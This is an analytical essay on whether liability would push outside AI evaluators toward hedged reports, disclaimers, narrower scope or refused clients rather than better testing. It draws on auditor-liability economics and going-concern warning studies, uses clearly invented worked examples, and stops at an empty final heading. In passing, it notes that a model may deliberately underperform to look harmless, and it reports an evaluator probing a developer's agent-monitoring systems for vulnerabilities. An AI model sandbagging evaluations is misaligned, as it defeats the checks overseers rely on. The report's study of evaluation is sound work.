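# Would liability make AI evaluators hedge their reports instead of testing better?

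## What an evaluator's report contains and how it can be made defensive

An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI model, or checks a developer's safety claims, and reports the result. Evaluators are one kind of certifier, a person or organisation whose report others rely on to judge something they cannot check themselves. Company auditors, credit rating agencies, fire-safety assessors and doctors who read scans are also certifiers, and all of them can be taken to court over a report that turned out wrong.

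Letting people sue certifiers may make them investigate more carefully, which is the usual argument for it. But a certifier can also lower its legal risk by warning more often, adding disclaimers or agreeing to check less, and these are usually cheaper than a better investigation. Researchers have studied that choice in several older professions. How AI evaluators would choose is still mostly a prediction, because the profession is young and courts have had little chance to decide what duties evaluators have and to whom.

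### From the developer's request to the report

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do seriously harmful things, such as help build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The developer usually starts the process, either by opting in to an outside evaluation or by commissioning and paying for one, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Either way, the developer controls the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for stricter outside checks on AI companies, reports that evaluators are funded by a mix of these payments and philanthropy. The law does not yet require much of this. Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, but California's new scheme for designating evaluators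 does not require developers to hire one.

The evaluator then needs access to the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluators get it through an API, an interface that lets them send prompts and read the answers much as a customer's software would. Some also get a version of the model with its safeguards removed, or can read the model's written reasoning. Brundage and colleagues reported that evaluators also had little time, rarely more than a few weeks and often only days.

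Evaluators have started to get deeper access. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have.

Once it has access to the model, the evaluator sets tasks that stand in for the harmful activity and tries to get the model to perform as well as it can, an effort called elicitation. The tasks may measure the wrong skill. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a hacking exercise that may test skill at puzzles rather than at real attacks. A dangerous model can also look harmless if elicitation is weak or if the model deliberately underperforms.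 So a test can show that a model has a certain level of ability, but it can't rule out that the model is capable of more.

The conclusion usually concerns a threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards. A developer might claim, to borrow the Frontier Model Forum's example, that its model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development", and the evaluator agrees, disagrees or finds that it cannot tell. Brundage and colleagues want the report to give the scope of the work, anything the evaluator left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning behind them. Kalkar and colleagues would also tie every finding to one version of a system and to the uses and settings that the evaluator examined. (What evaluators write in practice is more uneven.)

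The developer reads the report when deciding whether to release the model or add protections. Insurers, investors, business customers and policymakers may also rely on it, and because hardly any of them could repeat the tests, they depend on the report's wording.

### Negligence and levels of assurance

Negligence means causing harm by taking less care than the law requires. A report that fails to flag a real danger does not prove negligence, since a careful evaluator can miss things too. A court compares the evaluator's work with the standard of care, which is the level of care it expects from a competent certifier. Written standards and common practice help set that level in older professions, but courts have much less to go on in AI evaluation. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI systems that were detailed enough to use. An evaluator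 therefore has trouble knowing in advance how much testing would protect it in court, which is one reason to seek protection by means other than testing.

*ISAE 3000 ED*, a 2011 draft from the IAASB, which writes international standards for assurance work, recognises two levels of assurance that an auditor can give. Reasonable assurance takes more evidence and supports a positive opinion, for instance that a company prepared its figures correctly in all material respects. Limited assurance rests on fewer tests and smaller samples, and supports only a statement that nothing wrong came to the auditor's attention. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, guidance from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, explains that the auditor plans both kinds of work around the same risks and the same idea of what counts as a serious error. Limited assurance leaves a greater chance that an error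 remains.

In AI evaluation, the first kind of conclusion would be "in our opinion the model does not reach the threshold" and the second "nothing in our tests led us to believe that it does". Selling the second kind is respectable as long as the reader knows what it is. Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels for AI audits and called the lowest "limited assurance". It involves weeks or a few months of work, mostly through an API, and they considered it the highest level reached in practice at the start of 2026.

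### Four ways to be defensive

Defensive assurance means changing a report or an engagement to lower the certifier's own legal risk without improving what the work detects. The certifier can word its conclusions more cautiously, add disclaimers, narrow the scope or refuse the client. Defensive changes are hard to identify because a certifier may do much the same things for other reasons. It may be honestly uncertain because the evidence is weak, or it may be lenient toward a client that pays it or controls its access.

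Hedging is wording or grading a conclusion more cautiously than the evidence calls for. Suppose an evaluator spends three weeks on a model with its safeguards off, tries hard to elicit cyberattack skills, and sees the model fail nearly every task. The evaluator would be hedging if it drafted "well below the threshold" and then, after a call with a lawyer, changed this to "we cannot rule out significant assistance to attackers". The second wording would have been honest if the evaluator had been given only two days and a model that refused most of the prompts. If the model instead succeeded at a third of the tasks and the evaluator wrote "limited capability" because it wanted to test the next model too, that would be leniency. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators need developers' goodwill for future access and may soften critical findings to keep it.

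Fear of lawsuits can also discourage an evaluator from raising an alarm. People harmed by a model might sue over a danger the evaluator missed, but a developer might sue over a reported danger that doesn't exist. Brundage and colleagues raise the case of a company that contests a good-faith finding after its share price falls. Outside researchers who probe models already risk legal threats or loss of access, according to earlier work reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). An evaluator worried about both kinds of lawsuit may well word its findings so vaguely that they commit it to nothing.

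A disclaimer limits who may rely on a report or what the evaluator is responsible for. The classic form is "This report is for the developer only, and no other person may rely on it." In a report on bioweapons risk, that sentence protects the evaluator but gives the reader no information about the model. "We tested the June version without internet access" is also a limit, but an honest one, because readers can use it to see that a later version with internet access needs another test. A lenient evaluator would more likely agree to a clause that protects the developer by letting it keep bad results private.

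Scope covers what the evaluator agreed to examine, for how long and with what access. The same omission here can have any of the three causes. An evaluator might leave long, multi-step cyberattacks out of its contract because failing to detect a problem there would be the most likely to get it sued. It might leave them out because the developer would not provide the computing power to run them, in which case an honest evaluator would give that reason in the report. Or the developer's own tests in that area might have gone badly, so it asked the evaluator to look elsewhere. The omission is the same in all three reports, and only a true stated reason helps a reader tell them apart.

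Refusing the client is the most extreme response, since it leaves no report at all. An evaluator without biologists should turn down a bioweapons evaluation because it lacks the competence to do one. But a well-qualified evaluator is acting defensively if it turns down the most capable model on the market because one lawsuit could bankrupt it. Brundage and colleagues think this likely enough to recommend carefully limited legal protection for evaluators. They argue that evaluators, which have far less money than developers, may rationally decline the riskiest systems, where an outside check is most valuable. Defensiveness is easiest to distinguish from leniency here, because an evaluator that wants to please a developer would take the job.

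### Why more warnings do not prove better detection

Certifiers' motives are hard to observe, so it makes more sense to look at what they catch. An invented example shows why the number of warnings, the obvious measure, is a bad one.

Suppose an evaluator examines 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are dangerous. It scores each system and flags those above a cut-off. It flags 60 of the dangerous systems and misses 40. It also flags 90 harmless ones, so 40% of its 150 flags are correct.

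Then a court orders another evaluator to pay large damages for missing a dangerous system. Our evaluator lowers its cut-off. It runs no extra tests and every system keeps its score, but more systems now fall above the cut-off, including 75 dangerous ones and 175 harmless ones. Misses have fallen from 40 to 25, which would look excellent in an annual review, but only 30% of the 250 flagged systems are dangerous.

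The table compares these results with two other possibilities. In one, the evaluator finds the extra 15 dangerous systems through better testing, with no change in false alarms. In the other, it warns about every system.

| What the evaluator does | Dangerous systems flagged | Misses | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 60 | 40 | 90 | 40% |
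| Lowers the cut-off | 75 | 25 | 175 | 30% |
| Tests better | 75 | 25 | 90 | 45% |
| Flags every system | 100 | 0 | 900 | 10% |

Someone who counted only misses could not tell the second row from the third, and would prefer the last row to both. But an evaluator that flags every system gives its readers no information, because they could get the same 10% by picking systems at random.

The test for any profession under legal threat is therefore whether misses fell without a matching rise in false alarms, meaning roughly the rise that a lower cut-off alone would have produced. In the example, a lower cut-off produces 85 more false alarms for 15 fewer misses. If misses fell by 15 and false alarms rose by only 10, the evaluator almost certainly learned something new about the systems. Better access can have this effect. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability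 Evaluations* (2026) lists fewer misses among the benefits of letting evaluators see more, and there the gain comes from more rigorous work rather than from warning more readily.

Extra warnings that fail the test can still be useful. The lower cut-off produced between five and six false alarms for each additional dangerous system it caught. If missing a model that can help build a biological weapon does a hundred times the damage of delaying a harmless one, that trade is worth making, and the evaluator should have lowered its cut-off long ago. The worry is that an evaluator concerned about its own liability has no particular reason to choose the cut-off that best serves the public. A developer that has seen seven in ten flags turn out to be false alarms will also find the next one easier to dismiss.

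The count has to cover all 1,000 systems, including any that the evaluator declined to examine. Otherwise, an evaluator could remove most of the misses from its record by refusing the 100 riskiest-looking clients, without making anyone safer. Narrowing the scope of an evaluation also reduces recorded misses, because nobody counts a danger outside the contract as the evaluator's miss. Disclaimers don't change the number of errors of either kind, but they shift the loss from an error from the evaluator to whoever relied on the report.

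The test is also hard to apply in practice, more so for AI than for most fields, because someone has to find out later which systems were dangerous. After an auditor warns about a company, the company either fails within the year or survives. But when an evaluator flags a model, the developer may add safeguards or hold the model back, and then nobody learns whether the flag was right. Much of the usable evidence therefore has to come from other professions.

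### Power's argument about experts and their own risk

The general idea is older than AI evaluation. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued that experts whom society holds to account come to manage their own risk first. He started with auditors. The main risk in an audit is that the company's accounts are seriously wrong, but Power observed that audit firms had over the years begun to include the risk of losing their own money or reputation in "audit risk". He saw the same shift among other professions, insurers and government bodies, which were supposed to handle risks for other people but were increasingly busy avoiding blame.

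Versions of all four defensive forms appear in the lecture. Power expected auditors' reports to settle into standard, uninformative wording, and compared them to university references for students, which had become so bland that employers were paying consultants to investigate applicants instead. He complained of the "depressing ubiquity of disclaimer paragraphs". Auditors hesitated to give a public opinion on whether a company's internal controls worked, partly for fear of liability, and tended to do the narrower job of commenting on management's processes. Firms were also choosing their clients much more carefully. He did not blame the individuals, because he thought self-protection was rational for each of them and nobody could sensibly give it up alone.

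Power's lecture is thin evidence. He drew part of it from twenty years of back issues of two accountancy magazines, called those observations impressionistic, and gave no count of misses or false alarms. The lecture is better read as a hypothesis that others could test.

Power also doubted the common view that liability was the main cause of defensive reporting. He put more weight on reputation, the media and firms' own internal rules, and predicted that a change in liability law would make only "a small dent" in habits that had become part of how these organisations worked. If he was right, AI evaluators may hedge even with a legal shield against lawsuits. The matter can be settled by studies in which the legal threat changed while the other pressures stayed roughly the same.

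## How higher damages can produce caveats instead of more testing

Higher damages may not lead an evaluator to test better if adding a caveat removes most of the legal risk and costs less than a better test. Economists have built formal models of auditors who face lawsuits, but many of these leave out the option of adding a caveat.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. An evaluator is testing an AI system that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the danger is there, basic testing finds it 40% of the time. Thorough testing finds it 80% of the time and costs $0.5m more. Half of all misses end with the evaluator paying damages of D, in millions of dollars. (In the other half nobody gets hurt, or nobody sues.)

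When the tests find nothing, the evaluator can report that plainly or hedge. Hedging costs the evaluator $0.3m in lost business, because some clients would rather pay for a clear answer. But it cuts expected damages by 80%, because a court is less likely to side with a reader who was warned.

With basic testing and a plain report, the evaluator misses a danger in 6% of its jobs and pays for half of those misses, so its expected damages are 0.03D. Thorough testing lowers this to 0.01D. Hedging multiplies either figure by 0.2. Adding the cost of the extra testing and the lost business gives the evaluator's total expected cost, in $m:

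| Choice | Expected cost | If D = 10 | If D = 50 | If D = 200 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic testing, plain report | 0.03D | 0.30 | 1.50 | 6.00 |
| Thorough testing, plain report | 0.5 + 0.01D | 0.60 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Basic testing, hedged report | 0.3 + 0.006D | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Thorough testing, hedged report | 0.8 + 0.002D | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.20 |

Suppose first that hedging is impossible. Thorough testing then pays once D exceeds $25m, and liability does what its supporters want.

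If the evaluator can hedge, it starts doing so when damages reach $12.5m, well below the level at which thorough testing would otherwise have paid. Hedging cuts the cost of a miss to a fifth, which reduces the incentive to avoid one by the same proportion, so thorough testing doesn't pay until damages pass $125m. Damages can therefore rise tenfold without the evaluator running any extra tests. Thorough testing with a plain report, which is probably what the public would choose, is never the evaluator's cheapest option.

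The same thresholds work for other numbers. Let p be the chance that the system is dangerous and q the share of misses that lead to damages. Basic testing misses a share b of dangers and thorough testing a share t. Thorough testing costs k extra, hedging costs h, and hedging removes a share r of expected damages. Then:

- with a plain report, thorough testing pays once D > k / [pq(b − t)];
- with basic testing, hedging pays once D > h / (pqbr);
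- with a hedged report, thorough testing pays once D > k / [pq(b − t)(1 − r)].

A hedge that removes a fraction r of expected damages divides the threshold for thorough testing by 1 − r. Removing 80% of expected damages makes the threshold five times as high, and removing 95% makes it twenty times as high. A given level of damages therefore leads to less testing when the caveat works better in court.

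### What a hedge costs and whether it works

The result depends heavily on the $0.3m cost of hedging. If hedging costs $2m instead, the evaluator tests thoroughly once damages reach $25m, just as it would if hedging were impossible. At $250m it also adds a caveat, but it still tests thoroughly.

The evaluator hedges before it tests if a hedge costs less than the break-even price of $0.6m, which is more than thorough testing costs. It can choose a hedge that costs more than thorough testing because the hedge removes 80% of expected damages, while thorough testing removes only two-thirds.

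At prices a little above $0.6m, raising damages can, oddly, reduce testing. At $0.8m, the evaluator tests thoroughly and reports plainly when D is $50m. If a legislature doubled damages to $100m, the evaluator would go back to basic testing with a hedged report, because the caveat protects it against a larger share of a much larger sum.

In practice, how much an evaluator loses by hedging depends mostly on how readers react. An insurer might refuse to cover an AI system because the report on it is vague, and the developer would then take its next system to an evaluator that writes clearer reports. But once every evaluator hedges, the developer has no clearer one to switch to, and hedging loses an evaluator almost no business. The loss therefore probably shrinks as hedging spreads, though legal rules about what a report must contain could increase it again.

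The 80% figure is just as questionable. If courts gave little weight to standard wording, and a hedge removed less than 40% of expected damages, evaluators would turn to thorough testing before caveats, even if the testing cost $0.3m. Courts might also respect only specific caveats, which can take work to write. An evaluator can write "we cannot rule out significant assistance to attackers" without running any tests, but it has to run 40 attempts before it can report that a system found the weak point in a network and failed to exploit it in 40 attempts. If only caveats of that kind protected the evaluator, and only thorough testing could produce them, the threshold for thorough testing would again be $25m, and evaluators would add caveats at $37.5m.

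A hedge may also be true. In the example, basic testing of 100 systems flags four of the ten dangerous ones and misses the other six, which are among the 96 that pass. An evaluator that called those 96 "safe" would be overclaiming. Stating the remaining risk of roughly 6% would make the report more accurate and might persuade the developer to run more tests of its own. This seems to me the best argument for legal pressure that changes only the report's wording.

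The benefit is limited, though, because the same sentence goes on all 96 clean reports and so cannot help anyone find the six dangerous systems. A reader who knew how little testing the evaluator had done could also have worked out the 6% without being told.

The example also counts only damages and costs. Suppose half of all misses become known and each of those costs the evaluator $25m in future business, whatever the report's wording. Thorough testing would then break even without any lawsuits. Power, who put more weight on reputation than on liability, would presumably expect such losses to matter more than D. But a caveat may also protect a reputation, since an evaluator that wrote "we cannot rule it out" can point to that sentence after a miss.

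### Evaluators with little to lose

An evaluator can't pay more in damages than it owns. Suppose it owns $20m and a hedge works by lowering the chance that it has to pay. Any award above $20m then affects it the same way as an award of $20m. At that level, basic testing with a hedged report costs it $0.42m, while thorough testing with a plain report costs $0.70m, so no award, however large, would induce it to test thoroughly. Banning hedges wouldn't help either, because thorough testing only becomes worthwhile when the evaluator has at least $25m to lose. An evaluator with only $10m would run the basic tests, report without hedging and accept the small chance of bankruptcy.

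Dye (1993), in *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth*, formally modeled an audit market in which auditors have limited assets. In the model, audit fees depend partly on what the audit reveals and partly on the value of a possible claim on the auditor's wealth if the audit turns out to be substandard. A rich auditor is therefore selling something close to insurance along with its opinion. Simunic, Ye and Zhang (2013), in *The Economics of Setting Auditing Standards under Different Legal Regimes*, highlight Dye's result that tougher auditing standards can lower the average quality of audits. Damages cannot exceed the auditor's wealth, so past some point complying costs an auditor more than it could lose by not complying.

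Low skill can have a similar effect. In the model in *Auditors' skill, auditing standards, litigation, and audit quality*, raising the quality that standards require leads some less skilled auditors to do worse audits than before.

The wealth available to pay damages can also shrink. *Incorporation and the Audit Market* (Dye, 1995) models auditors who had been personally liable without limit and then gain the option of incorporating. The model predicts that the wealthiest will incorporate and then take wealth out of their corporations. An AI evaluator set up as a company or a non-profit has much of this protection from the start.

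### When careful work is a defence

So far, the evaluator has paid damages for half of its misses, however well it tested. Under negligence law, a certifier that met the standard of care is supposed to owe nothing for an honest miss. If thorough testing is a complete defence, the evaluator pays only the $0.5m cost of testing, which is cheaper than basic testing with a hedged report once D exceeds about $33m. That threshold is far below the earlier $125m, even though hedging costs no more than before.

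The defence has this effect only if the evaluator can predict what a court will accept. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would accept its thorough testing as careful enough, the threshold rises from $33m to $100m, where the evaluator hedges as well as testing thoroughly. The real chance may be lower, because there are no agreed criteria for auditing frontier AI systems.

Simunic and colleagues modeled this problem for company auditors. Investors hire an auditor to find out whether a project is good or bad, and more effort gives the auditor a better chance of spotting a bad one. If the auditor passes a bad project, the investors sue and a court compares the auditor's effort with the auditing standard. The standard's toughness is the effort that courts demand on average, and its vagueness is how far individual courts may depart from that average.

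An auditor can work hard enough to satisfy even the strictest court, do less and risk being held liable, or do so little that any court would hold it liable, and budget for the damages. When courts are fairly predictable, auditors never choose the middle option. They satisfy every court if the standard is not too expensive to meet, and ignore the standard otherwise. When courts are unpredictable, auditors do choose the middle option if the standard is moderately strict, and inducing the best level of effort requires larger damages.

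A slightly vague standard can make an auditor work harder, because an auditor that wants to be certain of escaping liability has to satisfy the strictest court. Simunic and colleagues cite earlier work by Ewert in which vague standards outperform precise ones, and a model by Willekens and Simunic in which more vagueness can raise or lower effort, depending on how vague the standard already is.

The model by Simunic and colleagues leaves out hedging, which causes the problem in the worked example. They assume that an auditor may not call a project bad without proper evidence, because an auditor free to do so could call everything bad and do no work, and investors would stop hiring auditors. That is a fair argument against blanket alarms, but hedging is milder, and an evaluator that adds a vague caveat to a clean result may still be worth hiring. Their model therefore shows how damages and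 vague standards affect effort when effort is the auditor's only protection.

### Refusing the client

An evaluator will turn down a job that it expects to cost more than it pays. In the worked example with D at $50m, suppose the evaluator would earn $0.8m before the costs in the table. If it can hedge, its cheapest option costs $0.6m and it accepts the job. If a law forbids hedging, its cheapest option costs $1.0m and it refuses unless the developer pays more.

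The model in *Auditor Liability and Client Acceptance Decisions* (Laux and Newman, 2010) centers on whether the client will pay more. Audit firms had long complained that heavy liability would force them to reject risky clients. Laux and Newman found that auditors reject fewer clients under moderate liability than under very weak or very strong liability.

In Laux and Newman's model, an auditor first spends money to learn how risky a client is, then accepts or rejects the client, and then decides how good an audit to do. The model separates the damages paid to investors from "litigation frictions", such as lawyers' fees, criminal penalties and lost reputation. Raising either one improves audit quality and raises the fee under assumptions they consider reasonable, but the two have opposite effects on how often the auditor rejects clients.

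Higher damages make auditors reject fewer clients. Investors who expect compensation after a failed audit will finance the company on better terms, and the company can use the saving to pay the auditor for its extra risk. Laux and Newman call this the triangle effect. By itself, it would leave the rejection rate unchanged. But higher damages also produce a better audit, which makes the company's project more valuable, so the company raises the fee by more than enough to cover the auditor's added risk to keep the auditor. The auditor then examines the client more carefully before deciding whether to accept it, and rejects fewer good clients. Legal frictions increase rejections because money that goes to lawyers doesn't lower financing costs, so the company can't fully compensate the auditor for them.

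The triangle effect requires that the people who collect the damages also fund the client, which will often not be the case for AI evaluations. The victims of a cyberattack are mostly strangers to the developer, and paying them does not make the developer's funding cheaper. For the evaluator, such damages would be more like lawyers' fees, and the audit firms' old complaint would be more convincing. Business customers who relied on a report are closer to Laux and Newman's investors, because the right to sue the evaluator might make them willing to pay the developer more.

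### Auditors who can choose how cautious to be

Theorists have studied how hard auditors work much more than what they report. In a review of the field, *The Theory of Auditing Economics*, Ye (2023) finds that higher liability increases effort under some conditions but not others, and lists its effect on auditors' reporting decisions as a subject for future research.

The omission can change the answer. *Evidence of Fraud, Audit Risk and Audit Liability Regimes* compares joint and several liability, under which an auditor may have to pay for the whole loss, with proportionate liability, under which it pays only for its share. A proportionate rule that greatly reduces the auditor's liability lowers the risk of a failed audit if the auditor chooses only how much effort to put in, but this result no longer holds if the auditor must also judge inconclusive evidence.

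*Auditors' Liability to Lenders and Auditor Conservatism* (Liao and Radhakrishnan, 2020) models the choice closest to the evaluator's. In the model, a rule lets a lender sue the auditor, who can make two kinds of effort. Informative effort makes the report more accurate. Conservative effort makes the auditor less likely to report a good company as good, which means more false alarms. The additional liability increases both kinds of effort, so testing and caution can rise together. Shareholders gain from the accuracy and lose from the conservative bias, and they prefer the stricter rule when the bias is small.

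The cost of finding problems may decide which response is stronger. *Conservative Accounting, Audit Quality, and Litigation* (Kronenberger and Laux, 2022) starts from the fact that investors sue far more often over overstated earnings than over understated ones. In its model, the threat of litigation makes companies report more cautiously only when the auditor's cost of detecting misstatements is relatively high, and makes them less cautious when auditing is cheap. This result carries over to evaluators only loosely, because the caution is the company's and not the auditor's. It does fit the worked example, where halving the cost of thorough testing halves both damages thresholds for it. Cheaper access and better tools might therefore encourage testing as much as larger awards would.

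Reducing audit failures can also harm honest clients. In the model in *Auditors' Liability, Investments and Capital Markets* (Deng, Melumad and Shibano, 2012), greater liability reduces audit failures and makes capital for new projects cheaper, but companies make fewer profitable new investments.

One proposed remedy is to regulate false alarms directly. According to a summary in the Journal of Accountancy, Boritz and Zhang suggested in 1999 that auditing standards should specify a rate for false alarms (type I errors) and how it relates to the rate of misses. Auditors bound by such a standard could not protect themselves by warning about every client. For AI evaluators, the rate would be hard to check, since nobody may ever learn whether a flagged model was dangerous.

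## Company auditors' warnings that a client may fail

A going-concern opinion is an auditor's published warning of substantial doubt that a company will survive the coming period, usually a year. These opinions are useful for studying liability because it soon becomes clear whether the auditor was right. A bankruptcy without a warning counts as a miss, and a warning about a company that survives counts as a false alarm.

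An auditor who is satisfied that a company's accounts are correct can give them a clean opinion and still add a paragraph warning that the company may not last the year, much like a caveat on a clean result. US securities law requires auditors of public companies to consider this possibility. But the auditing rules did not define "substantial doubt", the threshold for a warning, according to *Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives*, a study of how the politics of federal courts affect these warnings. Auditors could largely decide for themselves how likely failure had to be before they warned.

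Most companies that get a warning don't go bankrupt within a year. *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* covers 2,921 first-time warnings that US auditors issued between 1999 and 2015. Of the clients, 16.8% entered bankruptcy within a year.

The other 83% were not all healthy. Audit Analytics' *Going Concerns* counted 561 companies that had a warning in 2018 and none in 2019. Only 148 filed a clean audit opinion in 2019, and the other 413 filed no audit opinion. Some of those probably shut down or were bought without entering bankruptcy, and a researcher who looks only at bankruptcies would count their warnings as false alarms. A warning can also cause a company to fail, because the company may be unable to raise money afterward, as Kamath (2016) notes in *Once Bitten Once Shy*.

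These problems distort the error rates, but they have less effect on comparisons between places or years, which most of the research relies on.

### Warnings fell when auditors became harder to sue

In 1983 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that a negligent auditor was liable to anyone who could foreseeably obtain and rely on its work. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank critical of this expansion of liability, describes that group as essentially all present and future creditors and investors. California and other states soon followed New Jersey.

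Supporters of the broad rule, which made auditors liable to foreseeable users of their reports, expected it to improve audits. One court wrote that such a duty "may cause accounting firms to engage in more thorough reviews". A California court quoted that view in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992) but was not persuaded, and it cut the liability back. The legal research service Alexi reproduces the passage in *What is the effect of a liability-imposing rule of liability for auditors*. *Arthur Andersen v. Superior Court (Quackenbush)* (1998), on Justia, explains the narrower rule. An auditor is still liable to its client for negligence, and to people who rely on its misstatements in a transaction that it meant to influence, but not to everyone who might read the report. New Jersey restricted its own rule in 1995.

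*State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) found that financially distressed companies were more likely to get a warning in states where auditors faced more liability. Other differences between states could explain this, so the paper also used the two cuts as a natural experiment. It compared the change in warnings to companies in California and New Jersey after each cut with the change for companies elsewhere over the same period. As an invented example, if warnings fell from 12 to 8 per 100 distressed companies in California and from 11 to 10 elsewhere, the estimated effect of the cut would be a fall of 3 per 100.

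Warnings fell significantly in both states relative to the rest of the country. I find this the most convincing evidence that liability changes what auditors report. The two states are at opposite ends of the country and cut liability three years apart, so a national boom or a new auditing standard is unlikely to explain both declines. Both cuts were to liability to outsiders for ordinary negligence, the kind people usually have in mind for AI evaluators.

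A fall in warnings could mean that auditors stopped giving warnings they never believed in, or that they looked less carefully and missed more failing companies.

A US reform gives some evidence of how liability affects auditors' warnings. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder to bring class actions against auditors and limited the damages for a missing warning to the auditor's own share of the blame. Geiger (2001), in *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation*, summarised a study with K. Raghunandan of 383 public companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. The study found that after the Act, auditors were less likely to have warned about such companies before they filed. Because all 383 went bankrupt, every absent warning was a miss. The decline appeared among companies with few outward signs of financial stress, where auditors had the most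 discretion over whether to warn.

The Act also wrote the duty to report on going concerns into law, which should have pushed auditors toward more warnings, if anything.

In *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (2002), Geiger and Raghunandan also examined the audit reports of 1,871 companies under financial stress, whether or not they later failed. Auditors were less likely to warn in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and even less likely in 1999–2000. The researchers adjusted for each company's size, financial stress and any default on its debts. But the reform was national, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. The late 1990s were also good years for raising money, so some auditors may have expected weak companies to find new investors.

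These studies suggest that some of the warnings auditors stopped giving when their liability was weakened were worth having. The limited legal protection that Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI evaluators might have a similar drawback, making evaluators slower to raise an alarm.

### How the threat of a lawsuit lowers the cut-off

*Federal Judge Ideology* includes a simple model of the auditor's decision. The auditor has finished its tests and thinks the company will fail with probability p. If it warns and the company survives, the auditor loses L, because the client may sue or leave and the warning may put off other clients. If it stays silent and the company fails, investors sue with probability λ, and the auditor then loses W, the wealth it has at risk.

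Staying silent has an expected cost of pλW, and warning has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. The auditor therefore warns when

p > L / (λW + L).

Suppose that a false alarm costs the auditor $1m. The table gives the probability of failure at which two auditors start to warn, one with $20m at risk and the other with $80m. (The numbers are invented.)

| Chance of a lawsuit after a miss | Cut-off with $20m at risk | Cut-off with $80m at risk |
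|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 20% | 5.9% |
| 45% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 95% | 5% | 1.3% |

The smaller auditor's cut-off halves when the chance of a lawsuit rises from 20% to 45%, and halves again only when the chance reaches 95%. The richer auditor warns earlier throughout. If investors already sue it after nearly every miss because it can afford to pay, making courts friendlier to investors will hardly change what it does.

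This auditor has no option to investigate further, so the model cannot show whether its tests would improve as well.

### More false alarms and few extra catches

*Federal Judge Ideology* compares US regions by how friendly their federal appeals courts are to investors. It measures this by the chance that a random three-judge panel would have a majority appointed by Democratic presidents. Earlier research had found that where this chance is higher, investors sue companies more often, and their cases are dismissed less often and settle for more money.

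The sample contains 17,073 yearly observations of 5,134 financially distressed public companies from 2001 to 2014. Warnings from the Big Four, the largest audit firms, did not vary measurably with how investor-friendly the judges were. Smaller firms gave a first warning to about 10% of their distressed clients each year, and a one-standard-deviation shift toward investor-friendly judges raised that share by 0.88 percentage points. Companies in regions with more investor-friendly judges were no more likely to go bankrupt.

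False alarms by the smaller firms rose significantly and misses did not change significantly. The extra warnings therefore fail the test for better detection.

I wouldn't rely too heavily on the result for misses, however. Smaller firms audited about 39% of the sample (some 6,660 observations), so an extra 0.88 percentage points comes to about 59 warnings. If those were as accurate as first-time warnings usually are, around ten would have been right. Ten fewer misses in fourteen years would be very hard to detect statistically. The study shows that most of the additional warnings were wrong, as going-concern warnings generally are, but it doesn't show that all of them were.

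State and federal law also seem to affect different auditors. The state experiment involved cuts to liability for negligence, and Anantharaman and colleagues found no significant difference between the Big Four and smaller firms. In federal securities cases, outsiders generally have to prove intent to deceive. So the Big Four may be used to the federal risk but still respond to a change in the state risk.

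Auditors came under much heavier pressure after a series of corporate collapses between 2000 and 2002, including that of the energy company Enron. Fargher and Jiang, in *Changes in the audit environment and auditors' propensity to issue going-concern opinions*, compared auditors' warnings before and after the collapses. Immediately afterward, auditors issued warnings about more of the companies under financial stress. Slightly fewer companies failed without a warning, and more survived after receiving one. The additional caution did not last beyond 2003.

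This is roughly what a lower cut-off would produce. The cause is less clear, because lawsuits, insurance costs, press coverage and regulatory scrutiny all rose at the same time. The episode also fits Power's emphasis on reputation.

Kamath studied individual audit firms after a major accounting failure at one of their clients. From the 100 largest class-action settlements by audited companies, Kamath selected the 33 in which the company had also corrected its accounts and been investigated by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The study compared the audit firm involved with other firms, and the office that had done the audit with the rest of its firm. At that office, the share of clients that received a warning rose by 3.7 percentage points. False alarms rose by 3.16 points, and misses fell.

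Kamath concluded that the auditors had become too cautious, but the error figures seem to me to be weaker evidence of that. If both percentages describe the same clients, about 0.5 of every 3.7 extra warnings were right, or roughly 15%, which is close to the usual 16.8%. If the auditors had only lowered their cut-off for issuing a warning, the extra warnings should have been right less often than usual, because they would have gone to companies the auditors thought less likely to fail.

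Kamath's better argument is that the change disappeared after a year. An office that had learned to recognise failing companies would presumably not lose that ability so quickly.

Excess caution can also show up in the accounts. Hall, Judd and Sunder (2021), in *Auditor conservatism, audit quality, and real consequences for clients*, found that after a bank failed, its auditor's other client banks set aside more money for loans that might go bad. They estimated the increase at about 20% of the average provision, or $16.3m for a bank of average size in their sample. The larger provisions were less accurate and no more timely, and the banks later reversed them. In the meantime, the banks could lend less. The effect was weaker outside the years of the financial crisis.

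A bank sets its provisions jointly with its auditor, so the auditor may not deserve all the blame. Hall and colleagues also concede that a few unwarranted going-concern warnings for sound banks may be acceptable if failing to warn about a weak bank that later fails harms the economy enough.

### Whether the warning protects the auditor

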